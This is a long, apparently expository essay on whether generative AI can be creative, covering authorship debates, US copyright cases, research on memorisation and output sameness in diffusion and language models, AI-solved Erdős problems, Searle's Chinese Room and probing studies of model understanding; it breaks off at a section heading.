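The philosopher Sean Kelly argues that the people who receive a work help make it creative. In *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), he writes that it makes little sense to call an innovation creative unless some community of practice eventually accepts it. For example, a Viennese audience rioted at a 1913 concert conducted by Schoenberg, but his techniques later appeared in film scores and Broadway musicals.

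Kelly thinks a program that can alter its own rules could easily produce music as strange as Schoenberg's once was. But people came to hear Schoenberg's music as a vision of what the world should be. Kelly doubts that anyone who knows a piece came from an algorithm could accept it as such a vision. He compares AI to the trumpet, which helped Miles Davis be creative without being creative itself.

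He is more generous about games and mathematics. A Go strategy is good if it wins, whatever anyone thinks of it, and he grants that AlphaGo is creative "in some important sense". He also allows that people might consider a machine a creative mathematician if it solved a hard problem with a clever proof that experts could follow. But he denies that a machine can change the standards by which people judge music or mathematics.

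If a community's acceptance makes an innovation creative, then a community that adopted a machine's music and changed its standards to suit it would seem to make that music creative too. Kelly foresees that people may one day credit machines with creativity, but says this would only mean that we had "denigrated ourselves". So he does not let the community's verdict settle the matter, and relies instead on the claim that algorithms are not moral agents and cannot express a vision of human good. This claim brings back the question of agency, which looking at communities was supposed to avoid.

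### Whose intentions a generated picture carries

If a model has no intentions, any intentions behind its pictures must come from people. The prompter wants a picture of a certain thing. The programmers wanted a system that produces pictures to match prompts, but had no intentions for any particular picture. The artists whose work is in the training data had detailed intentions, sometimes for individual brushstrokes, but those were for their own pictures.

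Some of those intentions can still affect the result. A painter might seat her sitter beside a window so that the light brings out the shape of the face. A model trained on many such portraits may light a face in the same way. The lighting then has a reason behind it, but it was an artist's reason for lighting a different face, and that artist had no intention concerning the new picture.

Several people might share authorship of an AI-generated image. Vlaad considers this for *The Electrician*, an image of two women that Boris Eldagsen made with Dall-E 2 and entered successfully in the Sony World Photography Awards. Eldagsen did not build the system, and its developers did not write his prompts, so perhaps only the group is the author. Vlaad rejects this because it leaves out the artists whose work is in the training data, and nobody can tell which of them contributed what.

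Vlaad proposes that generated texts have no author, only a curator who discovers them. A text's literary meaning then depends on what readers would take an imagined author to have meant. The idea of a curator fits how people often use chatbots, asking for ten versions of a poem and keeping one. But accepting it means giving up part of the view that creative activity belongs to people, because finding a poem is a different achievement from writing one.

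### Prompting as making, commissioning or exploring

Jason Allen won a $300 prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. Many people were angry, although he had signed it "Jason M Allen via Midjourney" and the judges said they would have given it the prize anyway. In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Cross distinguishes two ways of understanding what someone like Allen has achieved.

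Under what Cross calls the production paradigm, the artist is trying to make a good picture, and people should judge the picture. This paradigm treats AI as either a tool or a collaborator, but neither comparison is quite right. A prompter cannot know exactly what picture a prompt will produce, whereas a photographer can in principle know exactly what a filter will do to a photograph. Collaborators, such as the assistants who make Jeff Koons's works for him or the people who light a director's film, have skills and make choices of their own, and many philosophers deny that AI can do anything comparable.

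Vlaad compares Eldagsen to a homeowner who tells contractors what colour to paint the walls, which is close to Misselhorn's comparison of prompting with commissioning a portrait. Both comparisons suit a single short prompt better than the hours Allen spent revising his. They also assume that somebody else does the work, and if the homeowner deserves no credit for the painting, the contractors do. With a generated picture, only the model is in the contractors' position, and people who hold the view discussed here do not want to credit it.

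Cross's exploration paradigm avoids this difficulty. The artist investigates how a model represents the world, and the pictures mainly record the investigation. Cross compares this to Marina Abramović's *Rhythm 0* (1974), in which Abramović set out 72 objects, including a gun and blades, and invited the audience to use them on her as they wished. She could not predict what people would do, but the work was hers because she set up the situation.

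Sofia Crespo's *Critically Extant* works in a similar way. She used an image generator to depict endangered and extinct species, including the Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey. The result does not look like a fish, because there are hardly any pictures of the species online for a model to learn from. Crespo wanted to show which species people have neglected to look at, so the failed likeness fits her intention even though she could not have foreseen the image.

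This is the most convincing example of generated art in which the creative activity belongs to a person, but it does not generalize to everything people make with these systems. Allen wanted an impressive picture, and so do most people who write prompts. Cross accepts that many works involve both approaches and recommends exploration partly because it gives artists more to do.

### How US law treats prompts

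In the United States, copyright protects AI-generated output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person that much control. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes how the Office examined a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The picture contained what the prompt specified, but also much that it did not, including the cat's breed and pose and a stray human hand.

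The courts have so far decided only the easiest case, in which Stephen Thaler listed his computer system as the sole author of an image. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 2 March 2026, as the National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT* reports. The appeals court left open how much control a person must have when using AI as a tool.

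Allen's lawsuit against the Copyright Office raises that question. He used more than 600 prompts, according to Mayer Brown (2026). According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compares Midjourney to a camera, while the Office argues that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, and *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes the case as still pending.

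The US Copyright Office's decisions about AI-generated pictures do not depend on whether Midjourney has a mind. Refusing to register a picture does not make the machine its author, so legally the picture may have no author. The Office can also register some parts of a work and exclude others. It registered the text of the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* and the author's selection and arrangement of text and images, but excluded the individual images because Midjourney had generated them.

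### Unforeseen results and agents that work alone

Coeckelbergh (2016), in *Can Machines Create Art?*, objects that people create the code but not the work, so some of the creativity seems to have "migrated to the technology". Unpredictability alone does not show this. Brooker and colleagues wrote a two-line program that prints a random number from 0 to 100. Nobody can reliably predict the number, but they set the limits, and it would be odd to credit the program with a decision.

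Still, the random number is an easy case, because any number will do. A generated picture has to suit its prompt, and most arrangements of pixels would not. People supplied the examples and standards that make a good fit likely, but none of them chose this arrangement over the others. Coeckelbergh suggests considering collaborations between people and machines as well as works by one or the other. That is a fair description, but it leaves open whether the machine's contribution is creative.

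The problem grows when an agent works for a long time without supervision. Farrell and colleagues observed in 2025 that even the newest models regularly began from a dialogue with a user. They accepted that an artificial system might one day have the abilities of an intelligent agent. Farrell and Shalizi have since repeated, in their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that it is a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. But an agent without motives of its own can still make many choices that no person makes.

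Suppose a woman asks an agent for a picture book about a lighthouse keeper and goes to bed. Overnight the agent writes a story in which the keeper befriends a seal, generates the pictures, and replaces two in which his beard has changed colour. She wanted the book, and she will decide whether to publish it. If the book contains something cruel, she and the company that built the agent will have to answer for it, as Microsoft did for tweets that none of its staff had written. The model learned what a picture book is like from other people's stories and drawings.

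But nobody chose the seal or rejected the beard. A government minister similarly takes responsibility for letters she has never read, but officials in her department wrote them. The agent has no officials inside it, so Farrell and colleagues' comparison with bureaucracy is weakest here.

Gaut, as well as Paul and Stokes, found much of an artist's creativity in such choices. The woman can therefore more easily claim the book's purpose and responsibility for it than claim to have created it. She could take back some of the choices by asking to see each draft and deciding what to change. The book would then be more her work, even if every page came out the same.

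## Whether the systems copy their training data or produce something new

The seal in the picture book about the lighthouse keeper may have come from a story in the model's training data, even though nobody asked for it. Ada Lovelace raised an older version of this worry when she wrote that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 1950, the computer scientist Alan Turing took her to mean that a computer can never surprise us. He replied that it can, because a person may know every fact that goes into a calculation without seeing what follows from those facts.

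But surprise depends on the viewer. If an image model exactly copied an obscure photograph, the copy would surprise anyone who had never seen the original.

Turing gave a better answer to Lovelace at the end of the same paper, where he proposed building a program like a child's mind and teaching it with rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside it. Generative models learn in roughly this way. Their developers set up the training but do not specify any particular picture. This answers Lovelace's objection as she stated it, but a critic can restate it by saying that the pictures perhaps come from the training data instead of the programmers' instructions.

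### What "new" could mean

In *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, Carchidi distinguishes two abilities that people often confuse when discussing whether language models are creative. Productivity is the ability to combine a stock of elements into new structures, by rules or some other system. English speakers, for example, can form sentences that nobody has used before. Creativity, in Carchidi's sense, is using that ability in ways that suit the situation, although nothing identifiable in the situation determines what the person says.

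The idea goes back to René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words when something acted on it, but could never arrange them in enough ways to answer whatever people said in its presence. Chatbots now seem able to give such answers. Carchidi thinks Descartes was asking for more than variety. In the twentieth century, the linguist Noam Chomsky and others used the theory of computation to explain how a finite system can generate an unlimited number of sentences. Their account did not explain how people say apt things without anything around them causing them to do so.

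According to Carchidi, language models are productive but not creative. A model produces output only when it receives input, and that output is appropriate only in the sense that it works for its users. He applies this view even to an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof was new and correct, but the model was still responding to an input. Carchidi thinks the same is true of agents, even those that try to anticipate what a user will want.

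Carchidi's condition concerns what prompts the maker to work, but a poem can be new whatever prompted it. A request for a metaphor about time does not determine which metaphor a model produces, just as a commission does not determine every detail of a portrait. Carchidi can point out that people also write without being asked, but this bears more on whether a model has aims of its own than on whether its work is new.

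Carchidi also relies on the disputed claim that no causal explanation is sufficient for what people say. His opponents think the causes exist but are too complicated to isolate. He answers that complexity does not explain why the words fit the occasion. He also repeats Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who could identify the stimulus for a remark only after hearing it. That is a good objection to Skinner's explanations, but failing to find a cause does not show that there is none.

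Turing thought that most people are not very original either. He compared giving someone an idea to firing a neutron into a pile of nuclear material. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough one it keeps growing. He guessed that most human minds are like the small pile and produce, on average, less than one new idea for each one they receive.

Researchers can at least test whether a model produces anything new by comparing its output with its training data. The model might copy a whole work, rearrange parts of existing works (close to what Boden called combining), or produce an idea that appears nowhere in the data.

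### When image models copy

In 2023, researchers showed that image models such as Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of their training pictures. Carchidi notes that people have also prompted language models to reproduce passages from *Harry Potter* word for word.

It is harder to explain why image models usually don't copy. As Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain, a diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could do nothing else. Suppose the training set contains only two pictures, each a single pixel. One is white, with a value of 1, and the other is black, with a value of −1. As in ordinary training, the noisy value *y* is *a* times the original plus *b* times the noise, which here comes from a bell curve. The probability that the original was white is

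1 / (1 + e^(−2*ay*/*b*²)).

If *y* is 0.3 when *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8, white is about 64% likely, so the network should guess a light grey. Near the end of generation, when *a* is 0.96 and *b* is 0.28, the same *y* makes white more than 99.9% likely. The program also keeps moving the pixel towards the network's estimate, which makes white even more likely in the next round. The pixel therefore always ends up exactly white or exactly black.

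Even with millions of full-sized training pictures, a diffusion model with a perfect network would only copy them. One training picture would gradually become the most likely original of the noisy picture, and the program would move towards that original until it had reproduced it. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that a diffusion model can make new pictures only because its network fails to learn its task perfectly.

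Training time is one reason for this failure. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 grey photographs of celebrities' faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. At various points in training, they generated 10,000 faces and counted a face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training photograph as from the second nearest.

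The networks took about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, regardless of how many photographs they were trained on. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps for each photograph in the set. With 1,000 photographs, training can therefore stop anywhere between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps and give good faces that are not copies. With 10,000 photographs, copying starts only after about three million steps. With fewer than about 330, copying starts before the networks can produce good faces.

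Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger sets delayed copying even when networks processed every photograph at every step, so small sets do not lead to copying just because the network processes each photograph more often. They think that a network first learns the broad patterns that faces have in common, and only much later the fine detail that depends on which photographs are in the set. If the set is large enough for the size of the network, copying never starts.

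These were small networks and tiny pictures, so the numbers will not apply to commercial systems. The test also compares whole pictures, so it would not detect a model that gave a new face one person's eyes and another person's chin.

### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli's theory describes exactly this kind of borrowing. It applies to diffusion models built from convolutional networks, which process an image through small windows. The theory makes two assumptions about these networks:

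- Locality: when the network decides how to change a pixel, it uses only the pixels in a window around it.
- Equivariance: the network applies the same rule everywhere, so if the picture moves to the left, the network's output moves with it. The network cannot tell where in the picture a window is.

A network limited only by equivariance could do little more than shift its training pictures sideways or up and down. Locality makes a much bigger difference because it keeps distant parts of the new picture from affecting each other. Each part still matches something from the training set, but one corner might match a photograph of a dog while another matches a photograph of a ship. When both assumptions hold, a patch from anywhere in a training picture can appear anywhere in the new one. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

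The patches still have to fit together, because neighbouring windows overlap. Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example is a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white, with three-by-three-pixel windows. Every pixel in a finished picture must then match the majority of the nine pixels in its window.

In a picture six pixels wide and six high, with opposite edges joined, three black columns next to three white ones satisfy the rule. A black pixel next to a white column has six black pixels in its window, including itself, and three white ones. A black column only one pixel wide breaks the rule, because just three of the nine pixels in the window would be black. Twenty pictures that are either plain or made of vertical stripes satisfy the rule, and eighteen of them were not in the training set. The number grows exponentially for larger pictures.

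To test whether real networks work this way, Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for the best estimate a network with these limits could make. The formula needs no training, but they had to measure the window's size in trained networks, where it shrinks as the picture forms. For each of four standard collections of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces, they gave the formula and the trained networks the same static and compared the resulting pictures. For the best-matched network on each collection, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

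The formula even makes the same occasional mistakes as the networks, such as trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms. By the last stages, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

Many diffusion models also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their formula on one such model, the median r² fell to 0.77. A formula that only copies whole training pictures scored 0.48, so their patch-based formula still explains a good deal. Attention often seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic of patches, but Kamb and Ganguli do not yet have a theory of how it does this.

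Sceptics are right, at least about the simpler networks, that the parts come from other people's pictures. The whole is still new, and it isn't an accident like Gaut's spilled paint, because the patches have to fit together, which rules out most arrangements. But this kind of newness is poor evidence of a mind, since a formula that compares patches produces almost the same pictures as these networks do, without evaluating whether the finished picture is good.

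### What blind comparisons can show

People can't tell how a model made a picture by looking at it. In a blind comparison, researchers ask them to judge the work without telling them who or what made it. When Michael Noll ran his Mondrian test on 100 people, only 28 correctly identified the computer-generated picture, and 59 preferred it.

If the viewers had seen no difference, about 50 of them should have guessed correctly. Only 28 were right, which suggests that many saw a difference but misinterpreted it, perhaps because they expected a machine's picture to look more orderly. The result therefore depended as much on what people thought computers were like as on the picture.

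Turing proposed a similar test for conversation. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing wanted this to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague. Carchidi objects that the game tests only whether the answers are convincing, not how the machine produces them.

When judges cannot tell two works apart, the works share whatever features the judges were relying on. This helps show whether a generated picture can please people or pass for a human one, but not whether it is new, because an exact copy of a Mondrian would do at least as well in a blind comparison as an original work in his style.

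Judges who know a field well can look for borrowing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed problems they had solved in their research but never published. For its second round, the organisers gave ten problems to four AI systems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three assigned to each. They assessed novelty and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. All the submissions came from AI systems, so the review did not compare them with human work, but the referees were much better placed than Noll's viewers to notice an old idea.

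Even expert judges can miss repetition if they see only one work at a time. For example, a poem may seem original to a judge who doesn't know that the system gives nearly everyone the same poem.

### The same metaphor for everyone

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of repetition in more than 70 language models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on ones people had sent to a chatbot. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They then compared the lists to score each pair of answers, with a score closer to 1 meaning that the two were more alike. Answers paired at random, usually from different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

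A model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two groups, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

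Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these comparisons exaggerate the sameness. Two metaphors about time will seem alike compared with a random pair of texts because they share a topic and a format. A fairer comparison is with answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score does not show that two answers express the same idea. However, the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which differences in topic cannot explain.

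They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and had another model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Some answers contained several metaphors. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

This corrects the claim about two groups but hardly makes the models look more original. If two people each got one of the 750 answers at random, both would get a river about two times in three. But time seems to be an unusually bad case, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

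Neither team collected metaphors from people, so these results do not show that models are less varied than human writers. The river is an old comparison, and many people would probably come up with it too. But a handful of models now answer requests from huge numbers of people, so a metaphor can be new to the person who asked for it even if thousands of others received it the same day.

Some of this sameness may be easy to reduce. Although 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8 when Jiang and colleagues tried a token-sampling method designed to increase variety, Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The less common metaphors already appear without special prompting, but mostly in answers from five models that tend to offer a list. When a model gave only one metaphor, it was a river 85.1% of the time.

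### Solutions to open problems

Mathematics offers a stricter test of newness, because a model cannot copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems associated with Erdős, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who considered them important and difficult. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks both human and AI solutions, listed 17 by 29 October. Many of these came from the results that accompanied OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on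 6 October.

A proof can be new even if it uses only known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians often solve open problems by combining known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. Experts will need time to work out how much is new in Astra's proofs. One proof, which Bloom finds surprisingly short and elegant, settles a 1962 conjecture about networks of points and lines. For another problem, Astra produced four proofs that seem to use three different arguments, so it was not simply repeating one solution.

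An earlier case offers some evidence of new ideas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that the model's work revealed a connection between two areas of mathematics that nobody had described before. This is still combining in Boden's sense, but the model combined ideas, whereas Kamb and Ganguli's networks combined patches of pixels. In the FrontierMath test, however, Bloom supplied the problems. He and Adamczewski note that the test measures how well a system solves problems, not whether it can find ones worth solving, which in much of mathematics is the harder part.

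## Whether the systems understand what they make

A system could produce a new picture or a correct proof without understanding either. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) presents the best-known argument that programs understand nothing. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

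### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle was thinking of programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate it, but readers know he didn't, and Schank's programs could also answer questions of this kind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols by their shapes alone. He follows the instructions and passes the resulting symbols out of the room. Unknown to him, the writing includes a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes out are answers as good as a native speaker's, even though he still understands no Chinese.

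The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle's argument is about what a program can achieve by itself. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine out of something else, though he thought it would need the same causal powers as a brain. He compared understanding to photosynthesis, because nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar.

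Rapaport's reply about simulated fires applies here too, since a program that does arithmetic really does arithmetic. Searle would concede little even in that case, because he says a computer that prints "4" in response to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like making sugar or more like adding, so neither comparison can settle it.

Searle later generalized the argument. He held that programs work on the form of symbols (syntax), that thoughts have meaning (semantics), and that syntax alone is never enough for semantics. The Chinese room is meant to make the last claim obvious, so the general argument convinces only people who agree with him about the room.

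### The systems reply

Many critics accept that Searle would not understand Chinese but deny that this matters. They argue that he is doing the work of a processor, which is only one part of a computer. The understanding might belong to the whole system, including the instructions, the stored symbols and his notes.

Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know which symbol means "hamburger". He adds that if taking in information and putting out results were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

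The comparison with a stomach is weak, because a stomach cannot answer questions about a story. Searle has a better answer when he imagines memorising the instructions, but he assumes that any understanding in his head would have to be his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block argue that the result would be more like two people sharing one head. Cole imagines someone asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers would not be about Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them does not show that nobody does.

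The systems reply undermines Searle's reason for saying that nothing in his Chinese room understands Chinese, but its defenders still need a reason to think that something does. The room's answers might describe a person who is no more real than a character in a novel.

The example also relies on an intuition about a man with a rule book, but real models are far larger than any rule book a person could work through. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person doing one every second would need more than 6,000 years per token.

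Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle's Chinese room argument to waving a magnet, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does make waves, but people cannot move it nearly fast enough to make visible ones. The Churchlands agree that the room would not understand Chinese, because they think it uses the wrong kind of computation, but they don't trust people's intuitions about such a system.

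### The robot reply

Other critics say the room lacks understanding because it is cut off from the world. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or eaten one. If engineers put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, these critics argue, its symbols might come to mean something.

Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he does not know this and sees only more symbols. He also points out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that running a program is not enough without the right connections to the world.

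The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong connection between a robot and a hamburger, and that some other connection might be the right one. This is fair, but to prove Searle wrong, someone would have to say which connections give symbols their meaning.

### A room that makes pictures

The same argument applies to image generators. Suppose the man in the room receives two lists of numbers, one encoding a caption and the other pure static. He does each round of a diffusion model's calculations by hand and passes out a final list of numbers, which someone outside prints as a portrait of a clergyman. The man did not know what the caption described, or even that he was making a picture. If the Chinese Room shows that running a program is not enough to understand a story, then running one is also not enough to understand what a picture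 depicts.

Pictures reach an image model as numbers, just as the camera's signals reached Searle as symbols in his thought experiment. If someone argued that learning from pictures connects a model with the world more directly than learning from words, Searle could answer as he answered the robot reply.

One difference is that the man would recognise the clergyman if he saw the print, but he could not read his own Chinese answers. He would, however, be relying on his own eyesight and knowledge of clergymen, neither of which came from the program. A camera also makes pictures that people recognise, so a recognisable picture is poor evidence that its maker understood the subject.

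Searle's argument applies equally to a model that draws shirts with three arms and to one that gets every shadow right. No test of a model's answers or pictures could count against it, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. To find differences between models, we need to be more specific about what they might understand.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Someone who asks whether a system understands a portrait it has made could be asking about any of these:

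- **An inner model of the subject:** something inside the system corresponds to features of the sitter or the scene, and the system uses it to make the picture.
- **The ability to explain and judge the work:** the system can answer questions about the portrait and notice, for example, that the collar is crooked.
- **Felt comprehension:** the system has the experience of grasping what the portrait shows.

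Researchers can look for an inner model by examining and changing the numbers inside a network. They can test explanation and judgement by asking questions and marking the answers. Neither method can detect felt comprehension without a theory of which systems are conscious.

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of a mind at once. If researchers found a similar arrangement in a language model, it would explain how the model's parts share information. It would be evidence of experience only if the theory is true and applies to machines, and Searle could still call the arrangement one more feature of the program.

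Searle's later accounts link understanding with consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument does not directly support this. The encyclopedia also describes a case that makes the link doubtful, in which someone hears the question "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, but has the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If understanding is a feeling, she misunderstood the question, yet she answered as someone who understood it would. People also say that toddlers and dogs understand some words without first finding out what the child or animal experiences.

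Objections to AI art rely on different senses of "understand". Gaut's requirement that artists evaluate their work is about judgement. Brainard's complaint that ChatGPT cannot enjoy cheese is closer to felt comprehension. Critics who say that a generator reproduces only the surface of things deny that it has an inner model, and researchers have tested this claim more directly than the other two.

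### Looking for inner models

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. They gave it only the moves, written like "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a description of the board. The model still learned to produce mostly legal moves. It could not have memorised every possible game, because there are far too many.

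To find out how it did this, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small separate program that receives only a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The probes used these to classify each square as black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Although the model had only received lists of moves, its activations contained a record of the board.

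Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), use this as their main example. They collect five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world, and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The system's internal states carry information about the world, as the success of the probes suggests.
- These states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in ways that make sense to people.
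- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. Researchers have found this for colours and directions.
- They came about through a process of selection, which Goldstein and Levinstein think training provides.

The condition that internal states affect behaviour matters because a probe might find information that the network never uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by changing the activations. In Othello, they could change the activations that represent a white disc so that they represent a black one, and see whether the model's moves then suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that language models' outputs depend on their internal states in this way.

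One objection is that language models learn only to predict the next word and so have no reason to represent anything. The Othello model is a good reply, because keeping track of the board helps it predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether chatbots have minds in the fuller sense of having beliefs and desires. This requires stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

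Searle thinks any information in a computer exists only for its programmers and users, so he would say the same of the model's record of the board, which researchers have to interpret. But the model's moves depend on that record whether or not anyone probes it. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly consider theories that explain representation in terms of physical processes, and on those theories an internal state can represent something because the system uses it in this way. Someone who thinks meaning requires consciousness will not accept this, however accurate the probes are.

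There is similar evidence for image generators. Also in 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg trained probes on the internal activations of Stable Diffusion, an image model that had learned from flat pictures. The probes could estimate the depth of different parts of the scene and separate the main object from the background, even early in generation, when a person would have trouble making anything out in the static. Changing these activations changed the finished picture.

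Some image generators do not seem to keep track of what they are drawing. Kamb and Ganguli's simpler networks, for example, produced trousers with three legs. A model that represents depth might still not represent that a plain white collar suggests a clergyman.

Much of the detailed evidence also comes from small models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that if a small network can form features that track the structure of its subject, a larger one should be able to as well, and that the evidence suggests larger models generalise better, if anything. But the paper cautions that a model able to form general procedures may not form them or rely on them. Findings can also be hard to reproduce on other models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated a published test of how a language model plans its rhymes and got a similar pattern of results, but did not find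 the internal features the original study described.

A system may also have an inner model of a subject but use it unreliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. In another test, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple code when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. Someone who understood the code would also do worse on improbable sentences, but probably not by that much. Newer models that reason step by step do much better on such tasks, although the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

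### Whether models can judge their own work

People who can write a good summary can usually recognise one, but *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposes that generative models can be better at making things than at understanding them. It suggests that this is because their training rewards them for reproducing expert work and encourages understanding only where it helps with that.

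"The Generative AI Paradox" (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising a news article. Each model wrote its own answers and also tried to pick the correct answer from several options. In ten of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the correct one. Both models showed this pattern in seven sets.

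GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the wrong ones were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People's accuracy stayed high even with the subtle errors. The models also made mistakes about their own writing. After writing a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, GPT-4 answered that they had sketched only one design.

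The evidence about pictures is weaker. Midjourney made the images and other systems answered questions about them, so the experiment could not show whether any one system understood its own pictures. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own work almost perfectly. The models tested are old, so the results do not measure how well current ones perform.

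*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that both answer questions and make pictures. It used 646 questions, written or adapted for the study, that a model could answer either in words or with an image. For example, a model might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or make a picture of him. Another type of question shows three ducks and two birds of another kind, and asks the model to swap the numbers.

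In tests comparing words with pictures, models were often better at answering questions than at making images. On questions about the world, an open model called Bagel was right 88% of the time in words and 59% in pictures, and it got both versions right for only 52% of the questions. It did better in pictures when following instructions for editing an image, with 76% correct compared with 59% in words. Teaching models a new fact in one form often made little difference to how they did in the other.

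These models date from 2025, but *What Generation Knows* (2026) reports that such gaps persist. Part of the problem seems to be transferring knowledge between parts of a system. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) found that when a model first worked through a problem in words, its understanding could guide the picture. A model that draws the wrong author may therefore contain the right answer but fail to use it when drawing.

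### Potemkin understanding

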